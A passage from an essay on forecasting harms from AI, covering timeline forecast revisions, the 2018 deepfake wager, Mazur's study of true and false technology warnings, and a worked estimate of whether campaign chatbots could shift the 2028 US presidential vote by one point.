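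The panel remained cautious in its long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

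An earlier forecast by the same panel already looks too low. The experts gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*). In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems.

The AI Futures Project made a much larger revision that month. In August its forecasters had reported slightly shorter timelines, in which they felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was speeding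 up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

These forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Institute's experts gave roughly a 20% chance that something similar would exist by 2039, although they answered before METR's report came out.

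Neither group's long-range forecast can be scored yet. The 4% figure can be scored only roughly, because the outcome is itself an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end of that range the model's error would be much smaller. Even so, the figure was too low, as such forecasts usually are, and the result surprised people who had expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

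### The deepfake wager of 2018

Forecasts of harm have been scored much less often. One of the few with a clear threshold was a bet among researchers in 2018 on whether, by the end of the year, a political deepfake would pass two million views before anyone debunked it. Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics program at Harvard and MIT, arranged the bet and doubted that such a fake would appear, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024).

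Those who doubted that deepfakes would affect elections seem to have been right. In December 2018, Hwang wrote in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* that deepfakes had not appeared in that year's midterm elections, and InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that they had affected the vote. Hwang argued that propagandists want the most disinformation for the least money, and that a simple photo edit was still much cheaper than a deepfake. He correctly bet that deepfakes would not matter in 2020 either.

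Researchers dispute why Hwang was right in 2020. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) argues that the many warnings created the conditions that kept malicious deepfakes from affecting the vote. If so, the skeptics were right partly because of warnings from people they disagreed with. Hwang had suggested that news coverage would put the public on guard, so his forecast allowed for some of this effect. But conventional fakes circulated widely in 2020 despite the warnings about manipulated video, which suggests that forgers mostly avoided deepfakes because they had easier tools.

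Unlike most warnings about deepfakes, the wager had a numerical threshold and a deadline. But the threshold counted views, which are a poor measure of harm. The believers would have won if two million people had watched a fake that changed no votes, and lost if a fake had reached only 50,000 people but tipped a close race.

The endpoint concerned elections, so it also excluded harm that deepfakes were already causing. In a reply to Hwang and another skeptic, writers for the legal site Lawfare pointed out that deepfakes had seriously harmed people, especially women, in ways that most of the public never saw.

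### Other scored forecasts of harm

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI scored was more relevant to AI risk in general. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

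A company can raise a rating because its model could help someone make a weapon, even if nobody ever tries, so forecasts of these ratings are not really forecasts of harm. Forecasters underestimated the weapons rating, but in the same field and the same year they overestimated the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did far worse than experts and forecasters had predicted. Both results can be right, since OpenAI was rating a later model and judging what it might enable, while the trial counted how many people did the work.

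The Forecasting Research Institute's first 38 answered questions include some about nuclear and biological weapons, but those about AI concern its progress, not the damage it has done. The next set of answers is due in 2030. Neither the Institute's review nor the 2025 survey scores forecasts of money lost to AI-assisted fraud, systems damaged in AI-assisted attacks, or deaths. Claims that forecasts of AI harm have generally been too high or too low therefore rest on case histories, such as those of election and sexual deepfakes, in which few forecasters gave a probability.

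### Why harm is hard to score

Scoring a forecast requires a question that people will still interpret the same way when the date arrives. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that tournament questions have clear-cut terms that messy real events lack. Prediction markets can disagree even about a magazine cover. When *Time* chose the "architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025, people who had bet on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won on Kalshi but lost on its rival Polymarket, interest.co.nz reports. "Will AI cause a major cyberattack?" would be much harder to settle, because the judges would have to agree on what counts as major and whether the attackers could have managed without AI.

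Forecasts of harm from AI are often hard to score because nobody has counted the harm. The FBI began tracking AI-related losses only in 2025, so its data couldn't have been used to score a 2022 prediction that AI fraud would double by 2024. A better question today would be whether the FBI's total for 2026 will exceed $1.5 billion, up from $893 million in 2025. The total is an imperfect measure, but anyone will be able to look it up.

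Forecasts of the worst harms are also hard to judge, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 5% a year. A forecaster who says 5% can expect an average score of 0.0475, and one who says 1% can expect 0.0491. The second forecaster has understated the danger fivefold, but it would take several hundred such forecasts to show this reliably. Until the first disaster happens, the second forecaster will have the better score. This is partly why the simple rule that nothing will change did well in the Institute's tournament, where many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

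In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Researchers had hoped to use accuracy about the near future to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### How both errors can happen at once

A forecaster can underestimate what AI will do and overestimate the harm in the same prediction. Suppose someone in 2022 gives an AI tool a 30% chance of working by 2025 and a 50% chance of causing serious harm if it works. Their forecast of harm is the product, 15%. Suppose the best estimates, given everything a well-informed person could have known, were 90% and 5%, which put the chance of harm at 4.5%. The forecaster's probability was then a third of the best estimate for the tool working, but more than three times the best estimate for serious harm.

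When a tool arrives early, the forecaster may reasonably raise the estimated chance of such a tool arriving to 90%. But if the estimated chance that the tool then causes harm stays at 50%, the forecast of harm rises to 45%, ten times the best estimate. Someone who remembers the election deepfakes might instead cut every forecast of harm to a third. That would help in this case, but it would have been a bad mistake with sexual deepfakes, because a working tool was most of what people needed to make them.

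A much better tool may attract new users, so a forecaster surprised by a gain in capability has reason to revisit the second number, but can't tell from the surprise alone how much to change it. In the 2025 survey, respondents underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half but expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only 0.6% did.

Corrections to forecasts work better when they are applied to questions similar to the ones the forecasters got wrong. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers had guessed too low on benchmarks, and their later benchmark predictions improved. Even then, the next error may go in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anyone who had treated the overshoot in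 *AI 2027* as a permanent bias and pushed back all of their later forecasts would have been adjusting in the wrong direction by November.

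## Which features of the evidence told the cases apart, and how to use them

Researchers can score a forecast only after its date has passed, so people deciding whether to act on a new warning need clues that are available when it first appears. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur looked for such clues in American warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971.

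### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur took the cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology. They included asbestos, thalidomide, DDT, oral contraceptives and the flavoring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). Mazur planned to judge each warning again with at least two decades of hindsight and then look for "hallmarks" of the true ones, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome. The judgments relied on the agreement that scientists reach about a hazard over time. Hindsight mattered because the verdicts on many cases had changed since Lawless wrote.

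Of the 31 warnings, 18 (58%) proved valid and 13 did not. Even a random sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 74%, and Lawless chose warnings that had caused a public controversy, which leaves out any that people ignored. The later count by Hansen and Tickner is not an independent check, because they took many of their 88 cases from Mazur.

According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources for the Future's review of Mazur's book, Mazur found that warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that were publicized with unusual effort were no more or less likely to be true, which supports giving very little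 weight to the volume of concern.

DDT shows that both clues can fail badly in the same case. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide, wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers still remembered a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Her warning therefore had neither mark of a true alarm, but DDT did serious damage to wildlife.

The clue about scientific institutions has to be applied carefully to AI, because scientists' opinions are not the same as their research findings. The chemists who warned about CFCs had worked out how the gases would destroy ozone. Many AI researchers also worried about election deepfakes, but nobody had measured how many votes a deepfake changes. Deeptrace, which was right about sexual deepfakes, was a company selling detection software, not a scientific institution.

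### Seven warnings compared

The table describes what people could have known on the date given for each case. It omits companion chatbots because nobody yet knows how much harm they have done.

| Case and date | Could outsiders check the evidence? | What had people observed? | Compared with older tools? | How the harm happens | Wrongdoers using it? | Anyone counting? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
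| Subliminal advertising, December 1957 | No | A seller's claim | No | Persuading many people | No | One TV station | False alarm |
| Psychographic targeting, March 2018 | Partly | An effect in a trial | No | Persuading many people | Yes | No | Probably a false alarm |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Partly | A capability | No | Deceiving many people | No | No | Very probably a false alarm |
| Election deepfakes, January 2024 | Yes | A capability and a few incidents | By a few skeptics | Deceiving many people | A few | Just starting | Mostly a false alarm |
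| Year-2000 bug, early 1999 | Yes | Faults in tests and in use | Does not apply | Directly | None needed | Partly | Part averted harm, part false alarm |
| Sexual deepfakes, October 2019 | Yes | The harm itself | No | Directly | Many | Videos, but not victims | Missed threat |
| AI-assisted fraud, 2019 | Partly | The harm, in a few cases | No | Directly, after deceiving one person | A few | All fraud, but not AI's share | Unknown |

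Sexual deepfakes, the one clear missed threat, differed from the four false alarms in two ways. People had already observed the harm, and it fell directly on a victim without anyone having to persuade the public.

The other features are worse at telling the cases apart. Anyone could check that deepfakes looked convincing, but this was evidence about the tool, and only weak evidence about its effect on votes. Wrongdoers were already active in two of the false alarms, though there were far fewer of them than people making sexual deepfakes. Counting incidents mostly affects how soon people notice a harm, and may have little to do with whether the harm is real.

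Hardly any forecasters compared the new technology with older tools, so we can't use that comparison to tell the cases apart. It is still probably the most useful thing they could have added. Comparing subliminal messages with ordinary commercials would have weakened the fear of subliminal advertising, and comparing deepfakes with fakes made without AI would have weakened the fear of election deepfakes.

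Five cases can prove very little about which features matter. Suppose someone invents six meaningless yes-or-no features and assigns each one by coin toss to the missed threat and the four false alarms. Any one feature has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the missed threat from all four false alarms, so the chance that at least one of the six does is about 32%. The chance that two or more do is only about 5%, but that figure overstates the evidence for the two features here. They are closely related, since a harm with an identifiable victim is easier to observe, and they were identified from cases whose outcomes were already known.

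Other cases show that the two features can mislead. All the warnings in Mazur's sample concerned health, where the harm falls directly on the victim, and 13 of the 31 were still wrong. The swine flu of 1976 had both features, because the virus had already killed a soldier, but the epidemic never came. A forecaster should therefore treat the pair as one modest piece of evidence, which is a reason to look harder at a warning but can't replace an estimate of how large the harm will be.

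### The procedure

1. **Fix the endpoint, size and date.** Write them so that two people who disagree about the technology would agree on whether the harm occurred.
2. **Choose two or three base rates.** Take them from different reference classes, before studying the details of the case. If they disagree, keep the disagreement in view instead of picking the most convenient one.
3. **Estimate each link with a range.** Make it wide enough that the truth should fall outside it only one time in ten. If people have observed a capability but no harm, the later links need especially wide ranges.
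4. **Compare with existing tools.** Subtract what the same people could have done with the same money and older methods.
5. **Allow for defense.** This includes laws and company rules, but also rivals who use the same tool.
6. **Name the observations that would move the estimate.** Work out in advance how far each would move it.
7. **Record the forecast and score it.** If the main question will be hard to settle, add smaller ones that will be easy.

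### A forecast for 2028

*How likely are campaign chatbots to shift the 2028 US presidential vote by at least one percentage point?* The election is on November 7, 2028. The shift is the difference between one candidate's share of the national popular vote and what that share would have been if campaigns and their allies had spent the same money on older methods. About 155 million people voted in 2024, so at that turnout one point is about 1.55 million votes. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT count only if a campaign runs them.

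According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of midterm campaigns already use such chatbots, which can hold thousands of text conversations a day. A congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" uses one.

**Base rates.** The closest reference class is campaign contact in general elections, where Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero. Text messages are a closer match in form. They raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News, but that figure doesn't measure any effect on whom people voted for. A third class is earlier fears about subliminal advertising, psychographic targeting and deepfakes as new tools of mass persuasion. Nobody has shown that any of them moved a national vote by a point. Those three cases are too few to rule much out, but all three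 reference classes suggest starting with a probability of a few percent at most.

Both parties could text most of the electorate by 2028. They will probably concentrate on the states that decide the election, but an estimate that 60% of voters nationwide will be invited, with a range of 30% to 90%, allows for a large expansion.

The best evidence on how many voters reply to and talk with a chatbot comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group supporting the liberal candidate sent chatbot messages to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that this took less than three weeks.

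Another company, Vector Political, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would be at least 125,000 replies if each text went to a different person. The higher rate may therefore include repeat messages and people who wrote only "stop."

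Researchers got almost the same result with online ads. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used ads on Meta, which owns Facebook, to offer people $1 to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Campaigns can ask the same voter many times over several months, so the estimate here is 2%, with a range from 0.5% to 8%.

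*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which people talked with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The share who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.13 percentage points with the pro-Harris chatbot and 1.41 with the pro-Trump one, an average of about 1.8. The Spokesman-Review reports a larger figure, about 1 in 25, presumably because it counts only people who had not supported the candidate beforehand.

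The same researchers tested chatbots supporting Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada. The gains were about 5 points for Carney and about 7 for Poilievre when his chatbot could use facts. Macdonald (2026), from the University of Toronto, reports that a chatbot that explained party positions without taking sides had little effect on party preference or voting intention. A range of 0.5 to 6 points covers most of these results and allows for some improvement in the models.

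**Whether the effect lasts until people vote**

About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American experiment, and 14% remained after five to ten months in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The effect of conversations in the final week would fade less before the vote.

Some of the effect may also disappear outside a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain if it ran on YouTube. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Voters who choose to answer a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for an ad to finish. But in the transcripts, people who came from the Meta ads engaged less than the paid survey participants did. If half the effect lasts and 40% of that carries over to real life, 20% remains, but the range is very wide, from 5% to 80%.

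**Chatbots add only the votes that older tools would not have won.** Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. If so, spending the chatbot money on ads would have won roughly half to three-quarters as many votes, and only the remaining quarter to half are an added effect of the chatbot.

Even that comparison favors chatbots, because it assumes that ads lose 99% of their survey effect in real life and chatbots lose none. If ads kept 14% of their effect, as the median expert estimated, a vote would cost about $7 and ads would be a much better buy for a campaign. That price is hard to believe, given the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, so nobody can yet say which tool is cheaper. An estimate of 50%, with a range from 25% to 100%, is probably generous to chatbots.

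Each party's persuasion offsets some of the other's. If one party has 65% of the conversations and the other has 35%, and both are equally persuasive, the net effect is 30% of the total. NPR reports that experts see Republicans adopting AI faster than Democrats, but a presidential campaign that is losing ground has a strong reason to copy its rival. The range for the net effect is 10% to 90% of the total.

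Other defenses look weak. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This may discourage replies, but Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive when it called itself a human or an AI. Companies can also refuse to supply the models. OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated two presidential candidates in the 2024 race, but one of them, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, returned with another provider, according to the Social Science Research Council.

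For each link, the last column of the next table shows the factor by which the central result would grow if that link rose to its ceiling. The ceiling for the shares is 100%. The ceiling for the shift per conversation is 13.9 points, the average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on policy issues in their first two studies.

| Link | Low | Central | High | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
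| Voters invited | 30% | 60% | 90% | 1.7 times |
| Invited voters who talk | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 50 times |
| Vote shift per conversation | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 6 points | 8 times |
| Effect that survives until people vote | 5% | 20% | 80% | 5 times |
| Votes that older tools would not have won | 25% | 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| Effect left by the other side's chatbots | 10% | 30% | 90% | 3 times |

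Multiplying the central estimates gives

$$155{,}000{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.02 \times 0.018 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ votes}$$

A shift of one point would take about 1,500 times as many votes. The estimate ranges from one or two votes, with every link at its low value, to about 480,000 votes, or 0.31 points, with every link at its high value.

The forecast depends most on the share of voters who talk to the chatbot, because that share has by far the most room to rise. Money matters less, since 1.55 million votes at $48 to $74 each would cost between $74 million and $115 million, which a presidential campaign could afford. But if a campaign gains one vote for every 20 conversations, as Chen and colleagues assume, it would need 31 million conversations. At the response rate to their Meta ad, 3.5 billion people would have to see the invitation, about ten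 times the population of the United States.

### From the product to a probability

Multiplying the estimates for the six links gives 1,000 votes, but each estimate could be wrong, so the product alone doesn't give a probability. Suppose the uncertainty about each link follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 5% chance that the true value is above the high value. If the six errors are independent, the chance of reaching one point is below 1 in 100,000.

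But one cause, such as a large improvement in AI, could raise several links at once. If all six rose together, the chance would be about 2%. Even then, every voter would have to get an invitation, and about one in nine would have to hold a conversation that moved their vote by almost nine points. The full effect would also have to last, and the other side's chatbots would have to win nothing back.

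The chain may also omit a route to the same result. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting among their candidate's supporters by a little over 2 points. The chatbots also collect information about voters' concerns, which a campaign could use to improve its other messages. Neither route looks large enough to account for the missing factor of 1,500, but there may be others nobody has thought of.

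A probability of 1% is reasonable. It is far above what independent errors would imply, because it allows for shared errors and missing routes, but somewhat below the figure for six links rising together. Estimates of 0.3% or 2% are not seriously different from it. Anyone who estimates 20% should be able to name the links that are wrong.

This low figure applies only to the stated endpoint. The chance that chatbots tip one state is higher, because a thousand votes could decide a state in a very close election. The forecast also leaves out the danger that campaign chatbots give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse, which is Bayar's concern in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026).

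A slanted general-purpose assistant needs its own forecast. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots about politics 650,000 times a week. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing company and seems low for services with hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a forecaster would want a better count.

### What would change the forecast

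A single surprise should move this forecast only a little. If 20% of invited voters talked to the chatbot instead of 2%, the central result would rise to 10,000 votes, still only about 1/150 of the number needed. A randomized field trial would be the most informative because it would test several links at once. If a candidate did a full percentage point better in the precincts where a campaign invited voters to chat, the forecast should rise above 10%. It would also matter if one party used chatbots heavily and the other hardly at all, or if voters chose to keep talking to a chatbot for months.

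The main question will be hard to score, since nobody will see the 2028 election without chatbots. Smaller questions can test the reasoning behind it. A forecaster might record these two, both with a deadline of election day:

- Will a published trial that invited at least 100,000 American voters find that more than 5% of them exchanged three or more messages with a campaign chatbot? (15%)
- Will a randomized trial find that inviting voters to chat moved the vote in a general election by at least one point among everyone invited? (3%)

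If the answer to both questions is yes, the estimates for the links about reach and lasting effects were probably too low, whatever happens in the presidential race. If no such trial appears, a "no" to either question should not count as strong evidence that those estimates were right.

### Where the procedure fails

The ranges for 2028 come from models tested between 2024 and 2026, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. In experiments that began in December 2024, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign ad. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that newer models beat elite debaters. The two studies made different comparisons, so the contrast doesn't measure progress exactly. Still, a forecaster who settled on a figure in early 2025 would soon have had to revise it.

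The central result would have to double about every nine weeks to grow from 1,000 votes to 1.55 million in the 23 months before the election. That is very unlikely for campaign texts, but other links have changed as quickly. A 2019 forecast range for sexual deepfakes based on the number of skilled video editors would have been badly wrong once apps needed only one photo.

It helps to make the forecast conditional on such a change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that by 2028 voters will seek out conversations with campaign chatbots in large numbers. If they do, the chance of a one-point shift is 10%, and if they don't, it is 0.5%:

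$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% \approx 1\%$$

The total is the same as before, but now the forecaster knows to move to 10% as soon as voters start seeking out the chatbots. The method still requires the forecaster to think of the change beforehand. It also helps to give each forecast an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which nobody should quote it without checking the links again.

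Harms without precedent are harder to forecast because they have no obvious reference class and nobody can be sure that the list of links is complete. If five links are each uncertain by a factor of 100, and the errors all go the same way, the highest estimate is 10 billion times the lowest. The middle of such a range is close to meaningless, so the forecaster should report the whole range and look for precautions that would be worth taking even if the true value were near the bottom.

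The two features that set sexual deepfakes apart could mislead someone judging a possible catastrophe. Before the first attack with an AI-designed virus, people would have observed a capability but no harm, as they had with GPT-2 in February 2019. Waiting to observe a harm that starts small means losing some time and leaving some people harmed. But when the first occurrence could kill millions, forecasters have to rely on near misses, laboratory tests of individual steps needed to cause the harm, and evidence that someone is trying to cause it.
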